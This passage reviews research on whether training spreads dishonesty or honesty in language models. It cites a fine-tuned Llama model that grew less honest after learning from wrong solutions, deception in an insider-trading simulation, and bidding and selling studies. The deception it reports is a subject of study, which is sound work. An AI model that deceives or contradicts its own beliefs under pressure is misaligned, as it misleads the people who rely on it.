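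Training without competition can make a model less honest in general. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on maths solutions and then tested whether it contradicted its own beliefs under pressure. Its honesty score on factual questions was 56.9 after training on correct solutions and 34.3 after training on wrong ones, although another part of the same test showed the opposite effect. Because these models learned by copying errors rather than by competing, the result shows only that dishonesty can spread from narrow training. Honesty can also spread. *When Agents Collude* (2026) reports that general honesty training reduced deception in an insider-trading simulation the models had never seen, as judged by an automated grader.

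The other experiments tested models on tasks close to the ones they were trained on. Ying and colleagues tested their bidders on other contracts, El and Zou tested their models on new items in the same three tasks, and Abdulhai and colleagues trained and tested their honest seller only on houses. None of these studies measured whether a model trained to beat opponents later misleads real people who rely on it for help.
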